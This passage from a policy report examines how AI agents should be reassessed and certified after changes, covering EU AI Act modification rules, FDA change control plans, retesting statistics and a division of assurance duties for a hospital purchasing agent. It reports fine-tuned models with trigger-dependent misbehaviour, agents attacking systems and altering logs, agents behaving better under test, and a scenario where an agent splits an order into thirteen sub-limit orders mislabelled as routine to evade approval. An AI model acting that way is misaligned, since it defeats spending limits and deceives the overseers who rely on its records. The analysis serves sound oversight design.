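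The researchers chose those questions, so the 20% figure does not measure how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. In a control experiment, the training examples said that the insecure code was for a class on computer security, and the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared, so the flawed code alone does not explain it. In another variant, the model rarely misbehaved unless a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. An assessor who didn't know the trigger would probably have passed the model.

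Changing the text a model works from can affect its behavior as much as retraining can. In AISI's replay of Mythos 5's attack, adding a "DO NOT ATTACK" section to the model's summary of its work prevented most of the attacks. This result comes from one scenario, and the edit improved the model's behavior, but a hospital employee tidying up an agent's instructions could just as easily delete such a line.

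The setting probably matters too, as the OpenAI agents' joint attack on Hugging Face suggests. But the incident had no control group, so it cannot show how each agent would have behaved alone.

### When the law treats a change as a new product

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if only its current deployer will keep using it. A substantial modification is a change after the system goes on sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed.

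Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a system assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Together these changes probably amount to a substantial modification. The case is less clear if the retailer only extends the system to all its vacancies, retrains it on the past year's applications, or uses a settings screen supplied by the vendor to lower the shortlist cut-off, which can change who gets an interview without changing any code.

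Under the Commission's general guide to product rules, a maker reassessing a modified product can skip tests of aspects that the modification did not affect. For example, a kettle with a new handle does not need another leakage-current test. But the insecure-code experiment makes it hard to say with confidence which aspects of a model are unaffected by fine-tuning.

The party that makes the change may also inherit the responsibility. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer, integrator or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it:

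- puts its own name or trademark on the system, unless a contract allocates the duties differently;
- substantially modifies it, and it remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

If the hospital adapted its AI travel agent to rank applicants for nursing jobs, the third rule would make the hospital a provider, so it would have to assess the agent itself and sign the declaration. The software firm would no longer be the provider of that specific system but would still have to help the hospital. Since the July 2026 amendments, this help explicitly includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing, where relevant. The firm can avoid this duty by clearly stating beforehand that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. Many firms will presumably add that statement to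 their contracts, and their customers will then have to assess products whose inner workings they cannot examine.

Article 25 fits deliberate decisions best. Schnurr points out that staff may begin by using a general-purpose assistant to summarize applicants' CVs and end up using it to compare candidates, without anyone deciding to deploy a hiring system. An agent with broad access could start doing this work on its own while pursuing a larger task. Schnurr also finds no direct duty for a company to tell the original provider when it modifies a system. The provider may have thousands of customers and know little about how they use its product.

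A separate threshold applies to general-purpose models, which the law firm Orrick discusses in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). A company that modifies a model can become the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold may be sensible for deciding who has a developer's duties, but it would be a bad guide to when a model needs retesting. It would miss fine-tuning on 6,000 short examples, which uses a minute fraction of that computing power.

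The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are adding a feature, enabling a new kind of fine-tuning, and releasing the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. This definition is close to circular, because a developer has to know whether a change needs an assessment before it can tell whether the change counts. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write proper criteria. The model's developer would have to publish a report no later than the modified model's release. This duty would fall only on the developer, so a software firm that gave its AI travel agent a payment tool would not have to report anything.

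### Approving changes in advance

The FDA can review planned updates to AI medical software in advance. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan along with the product, and the agency reviews both together. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely impact. The maker can then release those updates without asking again. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the maker needs a new submission if a change is outside the plan or fails its criteria.

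A program called Fibresolve shows how this works. It examines chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, describe its first update under a plan:

1. **Agree on the limits.** The FDA authorized the plan with version 1. It specified which kinds of change the maker, IMVARIA, could make and how to test them. Version 2 had to meet the original targets and must not be worse than version 1 by 10 percentage points or more, allowing for chance.
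2. **Make the change.** Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 added a second neural network that also takes account of the patient's age, sex and lung capacity.
3. **Keep a fallback.** If those details are missing, the program uses version 1. This happened for 29 of the 300 test patients.
4. **Test both versions on the same cases.** None of the 300 patients had been in the training data, and surgical tissue had helped to establish the diagnosis for almost 95% of them.
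5. **Apply the criteria.** Of the 83 patients with the disease, version 1 identified 34 and version 2 identified 37. Version 2 also correctly cleared 191 of the other 217, compared with 188. Allowing for chance, the change in the share of sick patients identified lay between a fall of 1.2 points and a rise of 9.1, so version 2 passed.

The FDA set the test and the maker scored it, which saves the agency work but means it must rely on the maker to report the results honestly. IMVARIA is one of the affiliations listed on the paper. A pass also shows only that the new version is not much worse than the old one. Among patients whose lungs still worked well, both versions detected only 11.8% of those with the disease.

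The FDA has a sensible safeguard against gradual drift. If a competitor seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to one with a plan, it must compare its device with the version the FDA authorized before any changes under the plan. Most makers have not used plans so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 devices with plans among the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024.

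The AI Act also exempts changes the provider planned for in its initial assessment, including changes to systems that keep learning after sale. Schnurr notes that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define that assessment. For the hiring agent, which needs no outside assessor, the provider would write the plan, approve it and judge its own updates against it. Under the FDA's version, the maker also writes the plan and tests its own updates, but the agency must first approve the plan and can object that a margin is too generous.

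A plan for the travel agent could exclude new payment powers but allow new airlines and newer versions of the same model, provided each update passed a fixed set of staged bookings. This seems workable for spending limits. It is much harder for alignment, because there is no equivalent of the surgical tissue to check the answer against. An agent might also recognize a test and behave better during it, which Fibresolve cannot do.

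### Retest, certify the process, or keep watching

Reassessing the agent after every change is the most direct answer, and statistics largely determine its cost. Suppose the travel agent buys the wrong ticket in a fraction *p₁* of its tasks, and a tester wants to know whether an update has raised this to *p₂*. The number of independent test tasks needed for each version is roughly

*n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²*

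With the 7.84, the tester has an 80% chance of detecting a real rise and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The tester needs about 2,300 tasks to detect a rise in wrong tickets from 1% to 2%, and about 23,500 to detect a rise in passport leaks from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. If a staged booking costs 50 cents (an invented figure) and the software firm updates the agent weekly, retesting each new version would cost about $60,000 a year for wrong tickets and $610,000 for leaks.

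A frontier developer could afford more than that, but would run short of time. At Anthropic's recent pace of releases, a new model could replace the one being audited before even an AAL-1 audit was finished. Retesting also misses any change that nobody reports, such as a new entry in an agent's memory or a negotiation with another company's agent.

An assessor could instead certify the organization's process, checking that the software firm tests every update, keeps the results and holds back versions that fail, much as a notified body audits a factory's quality system. One audit could then cover fifty updates, which makes this the cheapest option for a small firm that changes its product often. But a certified process can still hide fraud, as it did at PIP, whose quality system had a valid certificate throughout. Even an honest firm with good procedures can use a test that doesn't measure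 the right thing. The certificate also wouldn't cover the hospital's continuing changes to permissions and instructions.

Continuous monitoring is the equivalent of market surveillance for agents, except that the supplier can monitor every unit it has sold. It can catch unannounced changes because it tracks behaviour and doesn't depend on a list of updates. However, it would involve processing a good deal of surgeons' private mail, and people would still have to check the alerts. If 1% of 100,000 daily tasks were flagged and each took two minutes to check, the work would occupy at least four people full time.

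How quickly monitoring detects a fault depends on who does it. A hospital that books 50 trips a day needs about 46 days to reach 2,300, and by then a doubled error rate could have produced dozens of wrong tickets. A supplier with 100,000 tasks a day reaches 2,300 in about half an hour, though it may not learn that a ticket was wrong until the traveller complains. The supplier should notice a bad model update long before any customer does, but it would probably miss a fault that affects only one hospital's mailbox.

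Monitoring misses harms that leave no trace in the logs, and it is not enough for harms too serious to happen even once. A log can show that the hiring agent rejected a nurse but not that the rejection was wrong. Agents can also alter the record, as some of OpenAI's did in July.

### Measuring how much retesting a change needs

Requiring a full reassessment when an agent gets a new tool, but not when an instruction is reworded, is currently based on a guess. To test it, researchers could collect, say, 200 past updates of each kind from suppliers of AI travel agents, run the full set of tests before and after each one, and count how often failures rose by more than an agreed tolerance. They could also check whether a short test of a few hundred tasks would have given the same verdict.

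If none of 200 wording changes made a material difference, the 3/*n* rule would put the true share below about 1.5%, and the short test would be reasonable for ordinary faults. If 30 of 200 model swaps made a material difference, every swap should get the full test. The researchers would have to include updates that suppliers abandoned, or their sample would contain only updates that had already passed someone's checks.

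Each version also needs to be compared with the one the assessor originally certified. Ten updates that each add 0.2 percentage points to a 1% error rate would triple it to 3%, though each would pass a test that allowed a rise of half a point over the previous version. Schnurr suggests periodic reassessment to catch such accumulation, but recommends otherwise exempting routine updates from the rules. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or contributed to the research series, and they would benefit from that exemption, but periodic reassessment is a fair condition to attach to it.

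Testers could measure the effect of memory by running the same tasks on an agent with an empty memory and on copies that had already completed 1,000 and 10,000 bookings. They could measure the effect of contact with other agents by testing one copy alone, then ten together, then a hundred. If the results barely changed, a certificate could reasonably cover these conditions. If they changed a lot, it should state how much memory and how many other agents it covers.

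Some of the most useful data may already exist, because developers and suppliers often send a random share of their users to an updated version and compare the results with the current one. These comparisons use real work, so they are less likely than staged tests to be distorted by an agent that behaves well when a task looks like a test. However, they are also experiments on customers, and Schnurr notes that it is unclear when EU law would treat such a comparison as testing and when as putting the new version into use. Suppliers could start by sharing the results of comparisons they have already run, and an assessor could check whether the staged tests had predicted them.

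## How the work could be divided

No single company learns of every change to an agent, so none could keep a certificate for the whole agent up to date on its own. It makes more sense to split "the agent behaves as intended" into separate claims and decide who should test, sign for and later recheck each one.

### Who should build which test

Somebody has to build a test before anyone can run it. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, compare four ways of getting tests of AI models built:

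- A government institute builds the test itself. It can use classified information and does not depend on AI companies, but the work is expensive and does little to help private testers develop.
- The institute hires outside experts to build the test with it. This adds specialist knowledge, and classified information can still be used, but coordinating the work costs time and money.
- A government or an AI company gives grants to independent groups. They can try experimental methods and repeat one another's work, but the funder has less control over quality.
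- The AI company builds the test. It has the expertise and can do the job cheaply, but it gains from a test that its own model will pass.

The memo's abstract mentions nine criteria for choosing among these approaches, but its text describes eight. Four concern the risk: how rare the necessary expertise is, whether the work requires secret information, how urgent the test is, and whether the builder has a good reason to want the harm prevented. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it requires, what it costs, what technical skills it takes, and how easily a public body could verify that the finished test works.

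Thurnherr and colleagues first rule out anyone who could not do the work. They then ask who among the rest would be quickest and who is independent enough, given how important it is to prevent the harm. A conflict of interest matters less if a public body could soon tell that a test was faulty.

Their worked examples all concern misuse. They assign tests of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons to government institutes, because these tests can require secret information and deep access to the model. For a study of whether a model helps people make such weapons with unclassified information, they recommend that governments fund several independent groups and perhaps also require AI companies to build tests that others can verify. They recommend the same for tests of hacking ability that need only the model's responses. They assign none of the examples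 to contractors working jointly with an institute, though this arrangement would presumably suit a test that needed both secret information and rare private-sector expertise.

Alignment is harder to assign. Thurnherr and colleagues note that deception is difficult to assess without methods that examine a particular model's inner workings. The developer has the access these methods require, but also the strongest reason to want a good result. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that a government institute could negotiate access for independent testers, who would then owe the developer less. Governments could also require developers to register their internal safety tests in advance, which would make it harder to omit a test that went badly.

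### What an outside assessor needs

Assessment by an outsider can still fail to protect people. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most consequential ways that AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A nurse rejected for a job could be worse off under such a law if the employer can answer her complaint by pointing to the audit.

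Some conditions for doing better appear in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside frontier developers. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It asks for at least the following:

- No developer owns or governs the evaluator, does other significant business with it, or makes its payment depend on what it finds.
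- Each developer lets in several organizations with different expertise, and they may say where they disagree.
- Evaluators publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company can redact material only within a time limit and for reasons such as privacy or security.
- The company does not retaliate over unflattering findings, and the evaluator's funding survives them.
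- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes the forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1, as full of loopholes. Its check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also cannot stop a developer from using the prospect of future access to influence a current evaluation. The forum could close the employment loopholes by rewriting the standard. The access problem is harder to fix, because a standard that evaluators adopt voluntarily does not oblige a developer to invite them back.

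### A purchasing agent in six hospitals

Suppose a group of six hospitals uses an AI agent to order supplies and schedule operating theatres. A software firm with 40 employees built the agent on a frontier developer's model. The agent may place orders of up to €5,000 with approved suppliers and must ask a manager about anything larger. It may move an operation to another time on the same day but may not cancel one.

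The hospital group wants assurance on four claims. This is one reasonable way to divide the work:

| Claim | Who holds the evidence | Who tests | Who attests | Who rechecks | Who answers for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model does not deceive its overseers | Developer | Developer, then an outside assessor with deep access | Developer for the model; assessor for what it tested | A second assessor, on a sample of the tests and after major updates | Developer and assessor, each for its own statement |
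| The agent stays within its permissions | Software firm | Independent laboratory | Laboratory | Firm at every update; laboratory at intervals | Firm for what it told the laboratory; laboratory for the certificate |
| The hospitals' settings are safe | Hospital group | Hospital group, with hired help if needed | Hospital group | Its internal auditors or insurer, after each change | Hospital group |
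| Incidents are reported | All three companies | An auditor who compares logs with reports | Each company for its own reports | A public authority, by sampling | Whichever company left something out |

The claim about deception needs two statements, one from the developer and one from the assessor, because they know different things. The assessor should keep its statement narrow. NTIA's *independent evaluations*, part of a 2024 report by the US agency for telecommunications and information policy, cites one commenter's view that audits should stay close to yes-or-no questions if auditors can be liable for false assurance. An assessor could defend "we saw no deception in these 3,000 staged tasks" in court much more easily than "the model is honest".

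An independent laboratory is best suited to certify the agent's permissions, because the limits are measurable and one certificate can serve every customer. The laboratory can try to make the agent spend €5,001 or cancel an operation.

Nobody outside the hospital group knows that a retired manager's account can still approve orders. A consultant could find this out, but only the group can decide who should be able to approve orders, so the group has to write the statement itself.

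However, nobody can fully test incident reporting before the agent goes into use. The hospitals could at least run a drill, which the software firm would know about in advance without knowing the date. They would report an invented fault to the firm and measure how long the report takes to reach the developer.

### Thirteen orders for gloves

In March, the developer releases a new version of the model that completes more of its tasks. The software firm runs its usual tests and switches to it. Staff at one hospital then ask the agent to order €62,400 worth of surgical gloves. Managers there are slow to approve large orders, so the agent bypasses them by placing 13 orders of €4,800 each and recording every one as routine restocking. The staff had meant to type €6,240, and a manager would have caught the error.

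Nobody had tested whether the agent would split an order to avoid asking for approval, although each party had done what it thought was its job. The developer had tested the model for deception, but only in staged software projects. The laboratory had checked that no order exceeded €5,000, and none of the 13 did. The hospital group had confirmed the limit and the list of suppliers, and assumed that the certificate covered total spending. The software firm assumed that the developer would have noticed a new tendency to get around limits.

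The hospital also unknowingly relied on the same evidence twice. The laboratory had used the agent's own records to judge whether it asked for approval when it should, and had trusted those records because the developer declared that the model did not deceive its overseers. The hospital saw the declaration and the certificate as two separate checks. If each check had a 10% chance of missing such a fault and they were independent, both would miss it 1% of the time (10% × 10%). If the laboratory's check failed whenever the developer's did, both would miss it 10% of the time. A third certificate based on the same declaration would leave the figure at 10%.

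The reporting could also fail. The hospital may treat the glove purchases as a budgeting mistake and tell only the software firm, which adds a daily spending cap. Unless a contract requires it, the firm may never tell the developer. The state laws on frontier models would not help, since €62,400 is far below their threshold for a catastrophe. Agents that other firms have built on the same model would go on splitting orders.

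An easy remedy is to require every signer to list what they have taken on trust, from whom, and for which version. The software firm's list would include "the developer has tested whether the new model gets around spending limits". The developer would have to confirm or deny this before the firm signed, and a denial would expose the gap before any hospital ordered gloves. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) asks for something similar in its design requirements, under which an assessment should cover every stage of a system's life and the people involved in each.

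Someone still has to compare the lists. The hospital group could do it, but a clinic with twelve employees probably could not. The laboratory that certifies the agent is a better choice, because it already deals with the firm and one comparison would serve all customers.

### Three overall splits

Lawmakers are unlikely to draw up such a table for every product. They could instead choose a general rule, such as one of the three below. The entries show who, apart from the company making each claim, would check it:

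| Claim | Developer declares, government polices | Certified model, deployer's acceptance test | Licensed verifiers for the largest developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model does not deceive its overseers | The authority, if it can get access | Independent assessor | Verifier |
| The agent stays within its permissions | The authority, by spot checks | Each hospital | Nobody |
| The hospitals' settings are safe | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
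| Incidents are reported | The authority | Nobody | Verifier, for the developer's reports only |

All three rules leave hospitals responsible for their own settings. Whichever rule lawmakers chose, an insurer that pays for mistaken orders would have a reason to examine those settings.

#### Developers declare and the government polices

Here the developer signs a declaration for its model, and the software firm signs one for its agent. An authority tests products already in use and penalizes false declarations. As with electrical goods, this needs a well-funded authority, requirements precise enough to prove a declaration false, and harms that people notice in time to repair. A spending limit nearly meets these conditions. The hospital would soon notice 13 deliveries of gloves and could probably send most of them back. Deception fails the last condition almost by definition, because overseers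 don't notice when a model deceives them well.

Small software firms would probably welcome this split because it costs them little. The Federation of American Scientists' memo *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* rejects it, objecting both to relying on companies' own evaluations and to letting companies choose their assessors. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to audits and fund the work with fees from companies that opt in. Its examples of products whose makers we don't simply trust include cars, toys and drugs. Cars are a poor example because American carmakers certify their own, but drugs support the argument well.

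Some developers also want more than declarations. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* quotes Anthropic's statement in its policy framework that "self-assessment is not enough". In the framework, Anthropic calls for independent evaluators with pooled funding, and for safeguards against developers seeking out lenient ones.

#### A certified model and an acceptance test

An independent assessor could certify each frontier model, and each deployer could then test the finished agent in its own setting before accepting it. This split relies on two assumptions that look doubtful today. The first is that a model's good behaviour carries over to the products built on it, but a little extra training can change a model a lot. The second is that most deployers can test an agent competently, but surveys suggest that many have no settled process for doing so.

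It also requires enough good assessors. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from the British government's DSIT lists quality, skills and access to information among the problems in the UK's assurance market. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes current assurance work as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

This arrangement leaves out the software firm. The firm's product sits between the model and the hospitals' settings, so every customer would have to test the permissions for itself. The hospital group might think to try a split order, but a small clinic probably wouldn't. Certifying the agent product as well would fill the gap, but the firm would pass the cost on to its customers.

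Small clinics would have good reason to reject the acceptance test. Bak-Coleman would presumably doubt the certificate if the assessor hoped to get more work from the developer. Developers might resist a compulsory certificate, since the Frontier Model Forum wants them to decide when to involve assessors.

#### Licensed verifiers for the largest developers

The remaining option requires outside assessment only for a few companies, as the FRONTIER Act's highest tier does, and leaves everyone else to existing law. Of the options, it needs the fewest assessors, who are scarce. But it relies on the assumptions that the gravest dangers come from the largest developers, that revenue and spending are good enough signs of danger, and that the government can recognize a bad verifier. A small firm with a dangerous agent would not need a verifier, because these tiers sort companies by size instead of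 sorting products by the harm they could do, as medical device law does.

California has moved some way in this direction with SB 813. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2026 to establish standards for IVOs. Newsom also signed a law creating a registry of evaluators, and asked experts to advise by November on whether the most powerful developers should have to accept evaluators inside their companies. Under the licensing system Fathom promotes, a model loses its certification if it falls below the standard, and an IVO loses its licence if it doesn't stay independent of the industry.

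Weil would reject this split and rely on insurers instead. People harmed by ordinary products have a different complaint, which is that a verifier looking only for catastrophes would have no reason to examine an agent that rejects every nurse with a two-year gap in employment. The verifier might discover the habit of splitting orders by luck, because it would check whether the model deceives its overseers.
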